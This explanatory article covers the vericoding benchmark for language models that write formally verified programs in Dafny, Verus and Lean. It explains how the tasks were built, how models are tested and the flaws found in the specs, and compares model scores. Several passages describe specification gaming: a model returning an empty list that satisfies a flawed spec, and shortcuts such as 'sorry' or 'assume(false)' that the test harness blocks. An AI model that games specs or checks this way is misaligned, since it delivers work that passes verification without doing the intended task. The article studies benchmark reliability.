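# The vericoding benchmark (2025): testing whether language models can write formally verified programs

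## What vericoding is and why a benchmark was needed

Vericoding is the use of a language model to write a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program is correct. The model starts from a formal specification, or spec, which uses a formal language to define the program's inputs and outputs and how they must be related. In vibe coding, by contrast, a model writes a program from a description in ordinary language without proving it correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named the task in *A benchmark for vericoding* and released 12,504 specs in the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean for testing models. Together, off-the-shelf models from that year solved 82% of the Dafny tasks they tried, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

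The thirteen researchers work at the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bursuc and colleagues posted *A Benchmark For Vericoding* on the preprint server arXiv on 26 September 2025, and its README lists it as under review at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2026) were scheduled to present it on 11 January 2026 at the Dafny workshop of POPL, a programming languages conference, in Rennes. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026 with a different first author, so a citation to Chiosa, Bursuc and colleagues (2026) refers to the same work.

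### Testing and proof

People usually test a program by running it on some inputs and checking the outputs, but each run checks only one case. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many for any test suite to cover. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is a practical problem for AI-written code. HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems for language models, needed a successor called HumanEval+ because finite test suites kept missing important bugs, according to the launch page of VeriBench, another benchmark for Lean.

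The spec gives the function's name, the types of its inputs and outputs, a precondition that the inputs are assumed to meet, and a postcondition that the result must meet. The implementation is the code that runs, and the proof is a formal argument that this code meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. The verifier is the program that accepts or rejects the proof. Because of this check, it matters little how unreliable the author of the code is. If a language model produces nine wrong attempts and one right one, the verifier will accept only the right one.

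No verifier can check, however, that the spec expresses what its author intended. *Getting Started with Dafny*, the language's introductory guide, gives the example of a function meant to compute the absolute value of a number. If the only postcondition is that the result must not be negative, a program that returns 0 for every input passes verification. This spec is weak because it also accepts programs its author would call wrong. Adding the condition that the result must equal either the input or its negation fixes it. Verification thus moves the burden from writing correct code to writing correct specs. The guide argues for this exchange on the grounds that specs are often shorter and more direct than the code, which is plausible for small functions like this one.

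### One task worked through

A task that Bursuc and colleagues wrote themselves, as part of a set on the big-number arithmetic used in cryptography, asks for the sum of two binary numbers. It appears in all three languages, as DB0000 in Dafny, VB0000 in Verus and LB0000 in Lean. Each number is a bitstring, a list of binary digits with the least significant digit first. The task file defines the value of a bitstring recursively:

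- the value of the empty list is 0;
- the value of a list with first digit d is d + 2 × (the value of the remaining digits).

So [1,0,1] has the value 1 + 2 × (0 + 2 × 1) = 5, and [1,1] has the value 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Given these two lists, a correct program returns a list with the value 8, such as [0,0,0,1].

The precondition is that both input lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the output list also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value equals the sum of the values of the inputs. Without the first part of the postcondition, a program could return the one-element list [8], which has the value 8 under the definition above but is not a valid binary number. The postcondition still allows more than one output for the same sum, since [0,0,0,1,0] also has the value 8, but that is harmless here.

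The model receives this much and must write the rest. The code itself is easy because it is the addition children learn at school. Starting from the least significant digit, the program adds the two digits and the carry, divides the sum by 2, writes down the remainder, and carries the quotient. In the example, 1 + 1 gives digit 0 and carry 1, and then 0 + 1 + 1 gives the same. The shorter number is padded with a zero, so the next sum is 1 + 0 + 1, which also gives digit 0 and carry 1. The program appends the last carry and returns [0,0,0,1].

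Proving that this works for all bitstrings takes more. A verifier cannot know in advance how many times a loop will run, so Dafny and Verus need a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. For this program a suitable one is that, after i passes,

value(output so far) + 2^i × carry = value(first i digits of input 1) + value(first i digits of input 2).

Before the first pass, both sides of the invariant are 0. After two passes in the example, the output is [0,0] and the carry is 1, so the left side is 0 + 4 = 4 and the right side is 1 + 3 = 4. The verifier must prove that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. Once the loop has processed both inputs, the right side is the full sum, and appending the carry to the output establishes the postcondition.

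For the last step, the model also needs a lemma (a smaller theorem that the main proof uses), because the definition of value removes digits from the front of the list while the loop adds them at the back. The lemma is that appending a digit b to a list of length n increases its value by 2^n × b. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. For the empty list, the new value is just b. For a longer list with first digit d and remainder w, the value after appending is d + 2 × value(w with b appended). By the induction hypothesis, this equals d + 2 × value(w) + 2 × 2^(n−1) × b, as required.

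A different program avoids the lemma. A recursive function can add the first digit of each number and the carry, output one digit, and call itself on the remaining digits with the new carry. It recurses in the same direction as the definition of value, so a single induction proves that the result has a value equal to the sum of the two inputs and the carry. One reason to let a model write the code and proof together is that it can choose a program that is easier to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues let models write both, and a model may change its program over several attempts.

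### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. It translates the code, spec and invariants into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver tries to prove them automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to write out most of the proof. If it succeeds, the program verifies. If it fails, it may be hard to tell whether the code doesn't match the spec or the solver just couldn't find a proof, for example because the program lacks an invariant, an intermediate assertion or a lemma.

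Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language for low-level systems software. According to the Verus overview, its solver, Z3, usually cannot do induction on its own, so the programmer writes the induction as a recursive function whose postcondition is the claim to be proved. The programmer would have to supply the appending lemma above, for example.

Verus also poses a difficulty that rarely arises in Dafny, where integers are mathematical and can be any size. Rust programs compute with fixed-width integers, and an 8-bit signed integer can hold only values from −128 to 127. Verus requires a proof that no arithmetic operation goes out of range. The Verus overview gives the example of a function that multiplies a number by 8 by doubling it three times. An input of 100 fails at the first doubling because 200 does not fit, and the function verifies only with a precondition that the input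 is between −16 and 15. Specs can use unbounded integers, but according to Verus' *Integer types*, these are allowed only in verification code that never runs. So anyone writing a Verus program has to relate the unbounded integers in the spec to the fixed-width ones in the code that runs.

In the bitstring task, a Dafny program could convert both lists to ordinary integers, add them, and convert the total back to binary. This shortcut fails in Verus for long inputs, because the spec doesn't limit their length and a long enough bitstring overflows any fixed-width integer. Even a program that adds digit by digit needs an invariant that the carry is at most 1, so that the solver can verify that each small sum fits. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* describes some aids, such as operations that report an overflow instead of causing one, but whoever writes the code is still responsible for dealing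 with overflow.

Lean is both a programming language and an interactive theorem prover. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, the addition function and the theorem about it are separate items, and the task file leaves a gap for each. The model fills the theorem's gap with tactics, commands that transform the statement still to prove into zero or more simpler ones. *Functional Programming in Lean* describes the usual pattern, in which the induction tactic splits a goal into a base case and an induction step, and further tactics simplify each until nothing is left to prove. The grind tactic can finish many small proofs on its own, so Lean differs from the automatic tools only in degree. Still, the model generally has to choose the steps of the argument, where in Dafny it could often leave them to the solver.

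The extra work yields stronger evidence. According to *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, automated reasoning systems often give up guaranteed soundness for power and speed, and they can have bugs. An interactive prover requires a justification for every step down to the basic axioms, and most such systems produce a proof object that other software can check independently. "Machine-checked" therefore means something slightly stronger in Lean than in Dafny or Verus. In all three languages, however, the verifier takes the spec as given, so even a proof in Lean does not protect against a weak spec.

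### The case for a large benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues begin with the spread of AI-written code, citing Google's report in early 2025 that over 30% of its software was written this way. Such code can contain bugs that testing misses. Their examples of costly failures are the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket, the Shellshock vulnerability, which went unnoticed in the Bash shell for 25 years, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million devices. These failures are good evidence that testing has limits, but not evidence about AI-written code in particular, since the first two bugs are much older than it.

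According to the paper, only a tiny fraction of software is formally verified because verification takes far more human work than programming does. If models could write the proofs, people would have less work to do, and Bursuc and colleagues imagine compilers that verify code as a built-in last step, or a future in which people write only specs. Such models could also help proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which seek proved or quantitative safety guarantees. People would still have to write the specs, and according to Verus' overview, the preconditions and postconditions alone take substantial time in a large program.

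The argument for a vericoding benchmark is based on an analogy with mathematics. Researchers in automated theorem proving have collections totalling over 100,000 theorems, and Bursuc and colleagues credit these with helping to raise success rates on one benchmark from 21% to over 82% within a few years. On another, MiniF2F, the best score rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025. The timing fits the claim that large benchmarks help, but models and computing power also improved over those years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the benchmarks. Vericoding also differs from theorem proving because the model writes the program as well as the proof, rather than proving a fixed statement. It can therefore exploit a weak spec, which has no close parallel in mathematics.

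Few vericoding tasks existed before this benchmark. CLEVER has 161 tasks and VERINA has 189, all in Lean. The survey by Bursuc and colleagues lists no earlier vericoding benchmark for Dafny or Verus. Many existing tasks also involved only a single function, and in some the spec repeated the algorithm, so the model had little to invent.

Benchmarks for verifying existing code were somewhat larger, the largest of those listed being DafnyBench with 782 tasks, but they pose a different problem. The model receives both the spec and finished code and only has to supply the proof, which in practice means the missing invariants and assertions. It does not have to design a program, but it also cannot replace an awkward program with one that is easier to verify.

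Other benchmarks require more than vericoding does. VerifyThisBench starts from a description in ordinary language and requires the spec, the code and the proof. CLEVER and VERINA, in their original form, include writing the spec from documentation and require the model to commit to an implementation before proving anything. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) scores the parts separately, with one trial per task. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and sound and complete specs for 52.3%, but its proofs succeeded on only 4.9%. Proof was the bottleneck in these results, which supports the decision by Bursuc and colleagues to take the spec as given and concentrate on code and proof, though they acknowledge that generating specs is an important problem.

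The apparent size of the gap in the field depends partly on how one classifies earlier benchmarks. FVAPPS, a set of 4,715 Lean problems with formal specs, predates the new benchmark, and Quinn Dougherty worked on both. Bursuc and colleagues count FVAPPS as vibe coding because it also gives models a description in ordinary language. They include all of its specs in their own collection, where those specs make up about two thirds of the Lean part.

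## How the tasks were made and how a model is tested

### Sources and counts

Bursuc and colleagues took most of the problems from existing collections and wrote only a small part of the benchmark from scratch. The work each collection required depended on whether it already had formal specs.

Some tasks came from DafnyBench, VERINA, CLEVER and Verified Cogen, a JetBrains Research set of Rust programs with Verus specs. The researchers deleted the code, lemmas and proofs from these sources and left marked gaps in their place. They also split long DafnyBench files into tasks with one method each, discarded files that had no method, and removed the parts of VERINA and CLEVER in which the model has to write the spec.

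The Python problems in APPS and HumanEval come without formal specs, so a language model wrote Dafny specs for the test half of APPS, and a judge criticised them. FVAPPS already covered the training half of APPS in Lean. For HumanEval in Lean, the researchers used CLEVER, which adapts HumanEval problems and has human-written specs.

Two more sets come from the documentation of NumPy, Python's library for numerical arrays. The smaller states its specs as ordinary Lean theorems. The larger uses Hoare triples, which place a program between its precondition and its postcondition, and relies on a recent Lean feature to prove them. Bursuc and colleagues checked these specs by hand, but they write that some need another check because they missed errors. Finally, they wrote BigNum, the set that includes the bitstring task, in Dafny. It covers 13 functions, which they turned into 62 tasks by varying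 the helper functions supplied in each file.

They then translated the specs between the three languages, except for FVAPPS, which stayed in Lean. These are the numbers of tasks that survived the later checks:

| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (test half) | 677 | 536 | 676 |
| DafnyBench | 443 | 440 | 440 |
| NumPy, Hoare triples | 603 | 581 | 603 |
| NumPy, simple | 58 | 58 | 59 |
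| Verified Cogen | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| VERINA | 157 | 156 | 189 |
| HumanEval (CLEVER in Lean) | 162 | 161 | 161 |
| BigNum | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| FVAPPS | – | – | 4,006 |
| Total | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |

The researchers generated 12,504 tasks, which is the headline figure, but they tested models only on the 10,868 that passed the checks, so the smaller number is more relevant to the scores. Of the 1,636 excluded tasks, 709 came from FVAPPS and 486 from the Dafny files of DafnyBench. According to the README by Bursuc and colleagues, a separate folder holds specs that do not compile, for anyone who wants to repair them. The researchers count these specs because repairing specs is a normal part of verification work, and counting them is reasonable for a dataset.

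Outside FVAPPS, most problems appear once in each language, so the tasks there cover roughly 2,400 distinct problems. The abstract describes 6,174 tasks as new and unseen, but this figure includes translations of problems from older benchmarks, such as the Lean versions of the DafnyBench tasks.

### Translation and automatic checks

Every task file has tagged sections for the description, the supporting definitions, the spec, and the gaps for code and helper lemmas. To translate a task, a language model receives these sections and writes the equivalent in the target language. A program then checks the result. If there are errors, the model receives them along with its earlier attempts and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The model translates only the spec, which should be easier than translating a whole program. Translating the 172 Verified Cogen tasks from Verus to Lean used 1.1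 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and succeeded for 99.4% of tasks.

A translation can compile and still mean something different. Bursuc and colleagues therefore asked a model to compare each translation with its source and check that the preconditions and postconditions were still there. This catches crude failures, such as a postcondition replaced with "true".

Other losses are harder to prevent because the source is incomplete. The Dafny task DA0209 (D for Dafny, A for APPS) concerns a grid that the program receives as text. Its precondition requires, among other things, a first line with two numbers n and m that are both at least 3, at least n further lines, and at least m entries in each row. The file states this using functions that split text into lines, split lines into words and convert words to numbers, but it doesn't define all of them. In the Verus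 version, VA0209, the translating model filled the gaps with default values. The functions that split text into lines and lines into words both return only "dummy" for any input, and the precondition is simply "true", so it no longer requires anything of the grid.

A faithful translation can also copy a weakness in the original spec. One NumPy task concerns convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. The Lean spec requires only that the output has the right length, so a program that returns a list of zeros of that length satisfies it. The Verus version has the same postcondition.

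The researchers also ran automatic quality checks and used the results to score each set of tasks, grouped by source and language, from 0 to 100. The checks look for placeholder values, unfinished definitions, misuse of Verus types that are valid only in verification code, and near-duplicate tasks. Most sets score above 90. However, the checks flagged type problems in 150 of the 440 Verus tasks from DafnyBench and classed 42% of the Dafny tasks from the same source as near-duplicates. Near-duplicates make the benchmark less varied, since a model that can solve one will probably solve the other.

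Lean BigNum scores only 18.3. Nearly all of its tasks are near-duplicates because a few large tasks were split into many small ones. A more serious problem is that 49 of the 62 files supply an unfinished definition as context. The definition contains "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing part, and the prompt forbids the model to fill it in. There are 13 functions and 62 tasks, so counting one task per function leaves 49 others. This matches the number of files with gaps, which suggests that the unfinished definitions may be the added helper functions. In Dafny, a helper's postcondition describes its result, so a program can use the helper even when its code is hidden. A Lean definition has no built-in postcondition, so unless the file also includes a theorem about the helper, the model can prove almost nothing about what the helper does. A failure on such a task may not reflect the model's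 ability.

### The test loop

The test itself is simple, and the same procedure serves all three languages:

1. A script inserts the task file into a prompt and tells the model how many gaps there are.
2. The model returns one block of text for each gap.
3. The script searches the blocks for forbidden shortcuts and inserts them into the original task file.
4. The verifier checks the completed file.
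5. If the file passes both checks, the task counts as solved. Otherwise, the script sends the failed file and the error messages to the model, and the process continues from step 2.

Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on BigNum. If the last one failed, so did the model.

The most obvious shortcuts are "sorry" in Lean and "assume(false)" in Dafny and Verus. Both make the verifier accept a claim without proof, the second because anything follows from a false assumption. The Lean prompt allows "sorry" in early attempts, so that the model can get feedback on the rest of its proof, but not in the final one. A model might also try to weaken the postcondition. The script prevents this by inserting the model's blocks into the original file, which leaves the spec unchanged. Bursuc and colleagues also considered a trick in which a model opens a comment in one block and closes it in a later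 one, so that the verifier ignores the spec between them, but no model tried it.

It is harder to stop a program from calling a function in the spec that already computes the answer. Task DA0600, for example, requires a program that counts the multiples of x between a and b. The spec defines a function with the formula for this count and requires the program's result to equal that function's value. Since the file does not restrict the function to use in proofs, the program can return that value directly, and the model has nothing to design. The researchers hid such functions from executable code in some tasks. They accept that specs will always reveal something about the solution and place the responsibility on whoever writes them.

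Some Lean tasks come with unit tests, hidden from the model, as a further check on finished code. It's unclear how much protection these tests gave. The researchers consider the FVAPPS specs weaker than the rest. They write in the appendix that they applied the tests to FVAPPS, but in their discussion of the results they write that they did not.

Each attempt built on the previous one, and models could not start over. Bursuc and colleagues acknowledge that a model might therefore have remained stuck with a bad initial approach. A person writing a Lean proof constantly sees what is left to prove, but a model received this information only after a failed attempt.

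The researchers tried a few variations of the prompts but did not fully optimise them. For example, the Verus prompt includes an ordinary helper function that takes unbounded integers as inputs, although Verus allows these only in verification code. Better prompts and more attempts would probably have raised the scores, so the results are closer to a minimum for these models than to an estimate of what they could do.

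The researchers spent about $25,000 on access to the models. Their results file contains 55,397 outcomes. Testing nine models on all 10,868 tasks would have produced 97,812, so the file can't include every combination of model and task.

### A spec that accepts the empty list

LC0033, a Lean task from CLEVER, shows how a small error in a spec can turn a reasonable problem into a trivial one. The program should sort a list of integers and remove duplicates. For the input [3,1,3], the right answer is [1,3]. The spec has two conditions:

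- for every integer x, x is in the result if and only if (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result);
- the result is in ascending order.

One of the tested models returned the empty list for every input and proved that this satisfies the spec. Under the first condition, an integer x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. For the input [3,1,3] and x = 3, the left side is false because the result is empty, and so is the right side, because 3 occurs zero times in the result. An "if and only if" statement is true when both sides are false, so the condition holds. The same reasoning works for every other integer, and an empty list also meets the requirement that the result be in order.

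The spec is even weaker than this solution suggests. If a program leaves a number out of the result, that number occurs zero times and both sides of the condition are false for it, so the program can omit any of the numbers. For [3,1,3], the spec accepts [], [1], [3] and [1,3]. An input with k different values has 2^k acceptable outputs, only one of which is right.

The error is that "occurs exactly once" is inside the "if and only if". Moving it out gives three conditions:

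- for every integer x, x is in the result if and only if x is in the input;
- every x in the result occurs there exactly once;
- the result is in ascending order.

The empty list now fails for [3,1,3], because 3 is in the input but not in the result. The first condition determines which numbers appear, the second how often and the third in what order, so [1,3] is the only acceptable output.

### How common flawed specs are

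To estimate how often such problems occur, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specs were too weak, and another 15% were bad translations. In Dafny they found no problem with the models' behaviour, though the models gave trivial solutions where the specs allowed them. Many of the Verus specs had become weak in translation, while some of the Lean specs were already weak in the original sources.

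These percentages are rough because the sample has at most 125 outputs, five for each combination, and BigNum counts as much in it as FVAPPS, which has over 60 times as many Lean tasks. The researchers also looked only at successes. Weak specs are often easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the whole benchmark. On the other hand, the sample can't contain any spec that is impossible to satisfy.

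Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found far more errors in a later audit of CLEVER, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They had three AI agents write their own specs for all 161 problems and try to prove them equivalent to CLEVER's. They concluded that 80 of the original specs were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding, including the flaw in LC0033. In 48 of the 80, the cause was a recurring pitfall of writing specs in Lean, such as a missing pair of parentheses or an "and" instead of an "if … then". The vericoding benchmark includes all 161 CLEVER tasks, and its automatic checks gave them a quality score of 97.6, so a high score on those checks is weak evidence that the specs are right.

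Some of the errors make a task harder or impossible. In entry 100, the length of the output list must equal n, but the spec allows n to be negative, and no list has a negative length. Another entry cannot be solved without proving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Sosso and colleagues found that attempts at the proofs alone exposed only about half of the flawed specs. For most of the others, the agents produced a program and a valid proof that it met the flawed spec. A vericoding test consists only of such attempts, so it would miss many of these errors.

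CLEVER may be an unusually bad case. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) used a less laborious method on both CLEVER and VERINA. For each test case, they checked that the spec accepted the expected output, then searched at random for other outputs it accepted. Together with some attempts to prove specs equivalent, this revealed problems in 16 of VERINA's 189 tasks (8.5%). In CLEVER, testing alone found problems in 18 tasks (11.2%). These rates are close to the 9% from the manual inspection but are probably too low, since the 18 do not include the problem behind LC0033.

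*DafnyCert* (2026) offers a more systematic way to find such errors. It defines a spec as weak if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input. Anyone can check this by verifying and running both programs. LC0033 is weak by this definition, but so is the bitstring task, where two outputs may differ by a harmless final zero. A person still has to decide whether the spec's author meant to allow different outputs.

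The opposite problem is a spec that no program can satisfy. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger software projects, lets a model submit a machine-checked proof that a spec is impossible. *Vero* warns that without this option, errors in a benchmark look like failures of the model. The vericoding test loop has no such option, so a model that recognised an impossible task would still fail it.

Bursuc and colleagues reply that their problematic specs "still make perfectly valid vericoding tasks", though different from the intended ones. This is right in the sense that a model that returns the empty list for LC0033 has written a program and proved that it meets the spec, which is what vericoding requires. All the models were also tested on the same specs, so the flaws matter less for comparing models.

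A success rate measures how often a model can satisfy the spec as written, not how often it can solve the problem the spec was meant to express. If the manual inspection is representative, about 76 of every 100 successes met a sound spec. In the other 24, the program may or may not do what the original problem required. These unsound specs can raise the success rate, while impossible specs lower it for reasons unrelated to the model. We don't know which effect is larger. These flaws affect comparisons between languages most, because a pair such as DA0209 and VA0209 counts as one problem in two languages even though the two specs no longer describe the same task.

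## What the models scored and how far the scores generalise

### Single models and unions

The headline rates of 82%, 44% and 27% are model unions. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 and counted a task as solved if at least one of them solved it. The best single model in each language scored 9 to 15 percentage points lower:

| Language | Union of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
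| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean, without FVAPPS | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solves it is a fair measure of what someone with access to all nine could achieve, because they can keep whichever solution passes the verifier. But nine models with five attempts each make up to 45 attempts per task, and a single model would probably solve more tasks with 45 attempts than with five. Bursuc and colleagues did not test this, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from combining different models.

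The choice of model mattered more in Lean than in Dafny. Four models scored between 64.6% and 67.5% in Dafny. In Lean, GPT-5 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which came second with 11.9%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in Dafny, came fourth in Lean with 10.7%.

The Lean rate also leaves out the 4,006 FVAPPS tasks, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately because of their weaker specs. The union on those tasks was 41.8%. Pooling them with the other 2,361 Lean tasks gives

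(0.268 × 2,361 + 0.418 × 4,006) / 6,367 ≈ 36%.

The same calculation for GPT-5 alone gives about 31%. Leaving out FVAPPS is defensible, but the 27% then covers little more than a third of the Lean tasks.

### The rise from 68% to 96%

According to the abstract, success at "pure Dafny verification" rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These figures come from the 782 tasks of *DafnyBench* (2024), where models only add proofs to existing code, so they are not vericoding scores.

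The rise from 68% to 96% also compares one model with several combined. Claude 3 Opus scored 68% in June 2024, while 96% is the share of tasks that at least one of the newer models solved. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89%. That is still a large improvement, since the share of unsolved tasks fell from 32% to 11%.

Better models may not account for all of the improvement. Bursuc and colleagues kept the original prompts but doubled the response length limit, because recent models write longer reasoning. GPT-5 still reached the limit, and they attribute its low score of 72% to this. DafnyBench also draws partly on public GitHub code, so some of the solutions may have been in newer models' training data.

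Better tools can help about as much as a newer model. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) raised the older Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 16 points to 86%, using software that removes unnecessary invariants and suggests stored proof strategies. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) allows up to 20 attempts and keeps notes on earlier failures. It reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 68.5% with only one attempt.

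Breen and colleagues also tested their system on 250 competition problems in Dafny that required it to write both the code and the proof. It solved 56.4% of them and 28% of the hardest group, while a single attempt by GPT-5.5 solved 11.6%. DafnyBench, where the system scored 92.7%, is therefore a poor guide to vericoding performance. The gap between the system's two scores doesn't isolate the difficulty of writing code, because the competition problems are probably also harder than those in DafnyBench.

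Only 38 of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems passed the tests from the original competitions. The other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit, and none returned a wrong answer. The specs define what a program must return but not how fast it must run, so a slow algorithm that is easy to prove correct is acceptable. Translating the programs from Dafny to Python, which the tests required, slowed them further.

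### Descriptions, length and Hoare triples

Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether a description in ordinary language helps a model that already has the spec. They added descriptions to the VERINA tasks in Dafny and Verus and found no statistically significant improvement. The number of tasks that at least one model solved went from 137 to 136 out of 157 in Dafny, and from 73 to 59 out of 156 in Verus.

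The 9-point drop in Verus comes from a small sample. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so the drop is 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. However, both runs used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. The drop would be significant by that test if no more than about 50 tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse, but the paper doesn't report how many did. In Dafny, the margin of error is about 7 points in either direction. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but could easily have missed a small one.

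Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the spec predicted little, which makes sense because a short statement can need a long proof. Bursuc and colleagues give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The pattern for solutions doesn't show that length causes failure, since harder tasks need longer solutions and a model that keeps failing may add code with every attempt. The researchers also found that models wrote implementations easily and had more trouble with the proofs.

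The lowest score on any Lean source was 7.6%, for the 603 NumPy tasks written as Hoare triples. Bursuc and colleagues attribute this to the Lean feature for proving such specifications, which was too new to appear much in training data. The results in other languages give this explanation some support. Between them, the models solved 77.9% of the corresponding tasks in Dafny and 55.8% in Verus, so the underlying problems can't be very hard.

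### Does the ranking of the languages hold?

Bursuc and colleagues offer untested conjectures to explain the gaps between languages. For Verus, they point to overflow, the separate types for specs and running code, poor translations between those types, and a lack of training data for a new language. For Lean, they suggest that models have trained mostly on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about code, and that the models received limited feedback on unfinished proofs.

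The gap between Verus and Lean also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without the NumPy triples, the unions are about 40% in Verus and 33% in Lean, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 7. Scores were higher in Lean than in Verus on BigNum (12.9% against 4.8%) and on the simple NumPy tasks (52.5% against 37.9%), and within a point on APPS and DafnyBench.

A fairer comparison needs specs with the same meaning in each language. For *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts write such specs for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The tasks include sorting, graph algorithms and balanced search trees, and many depend on a property of the whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for example, every path from the root to a leaf must contain the same number of black nodes. Proving that one rotation keeps the elements in order is fairly easy, but a proof for insertion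 must show that the whole tree stays balanced.

After a solution passes the verifier, a language model judges whether it uses the algorithm that the task asks for. This removes solutions that cheat, for instance by assuming a contradiction, and those that replace the algorithm with a simpler one. These are the results for two models, with up to 15 rounds of repair for Gemini-3 Flash and 8 for GPT-5.3 Codex:

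| Language | Gemini-3 Flash, verified | Gemini-3 Flash, after the judge | GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | GPT-5.3 Codex, after the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that many easy tasks inflated the earlier success rates. Their own tasks are harder, but they overstate the difference by comparing their 40.3% with the earlier figure of over 80%. The earlier figure counts a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and no judge checked the choice of algorithm. Without the judge, single models scored 67.5% on the earlier Dafny tasks and 55.8% on the newer ones, a gap of 12 points rather than 42. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the 55.8% may include some cheating and came from a newer model that had more attempts.

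They also say that the earlier benchmark often gives the three languages different problems, or specs of different difficulty for the same problem. This is a serious objection to the ranking, and mistranslations in the benchmark support it. For example, the grid task lost its precondition in Verus.

Dafny's lead is the only part of the ranking that holds up. Both models did far better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. The order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. Gemini-3 Flash did better in Verus, while GPT-5.3 Codex solved more tasks in Lean before the judge's decision and the same number in both languages after it. Dafny's lead over Lean may be partly due to how the specs are written, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them identical across languages can make them unnatural in Lean.

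The errors that Gemini-3 Flash made partly support the conjectures about the gaps. In Dafny, the model fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the proof. In Verus, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds, as one would expect in a language with strict types and little training data. In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that do not exist, which a search tool could reduce.

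### Newer models on the same tasks

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a May 2026 master's thesis supervised by Max Tegmark, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the benchmark's own Lean tasks. The tasks came from BigNum, VERINA and Verified Cogen. Yao left out the sources whose specs were translated automatically from ordinary-language documentation or Python problems, or came partly from GitHub.

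In a set-up close to the original, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of these tasks, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 in 2025. The two scores can't be used to measure how much models improved, because Yao ran GPT-5.4 without step-by-step reasoning and the original paper does not record the reasoning settings it used.

Yao then changed the set-up in three ways. The models could reason before answering, keep the whole conversation instead of seeing only the last failed file, and search Lean's mathematical library for lemmas. With ten calls to the model per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3%. It used some of those calls for searching and submitted fewer than four solutions per task on average, so the gain did not come from more feedback from the verifier. With 50 calls it solved 95.0%:

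| Source | Union of nine models, 2025 | GPT-5.4, 10 calls, May 2026 | GPT-5.4, 50 calls, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigNum | 12.9% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| Verified Cogen | 44.2% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| VERINA | 25.4% | 60.3% | 96.3% |

Unfinished definitions in the BigNum tasks rarely made them impossible, presumably because a model can write its own helper functions. Of the 62 Lean files, 49 contain unfinished definitions. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 62, so it solved at least 41 of those 49, even if it also solved all 13 of the others.

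Yao's view that the benchmark is effectively saturated is fair for these three sources, but they make up only 18% of the Lean tasks behind the 27% figure and do not include the NumPy triples. Extra calls helped weaker models much less. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 36.6% with ten calls to 57.0% with 50, and it reached only 17.7% on BigNum.

Results on CLEVER, another source, are similar. Nine models between them solved 8.1% of its tasks in 2025. In May 2026, the best of the three agents that Sosso and colleagues tested produced verified programs for 92.3% of the entries with sound specs. The comparison is imperfect because the older figure also covers tasks with flawed specs, some of which no program can satisfy.

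In *P³* (August 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested agents in Lean with a budget of $30 and three hours per task. They had the model plan the program and proof together before writing either. This helps it choose a program that is easy to prove correct, such as the recursive one for the bitstring task.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.1% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean with joint planning and 39.0% without it. The earlier score was 11.7%, so most of the improvement came from the newer model, its tools and its larger budget. Li and colleagues did not test Dafny or Verus, so we can't tell whether Dafny would keep its lead under these conditions. Their best score on VERINA, 77.2% with GPT-5.5, is lower than Yao's, probably in part because they also required a suitable algorithm or running time.

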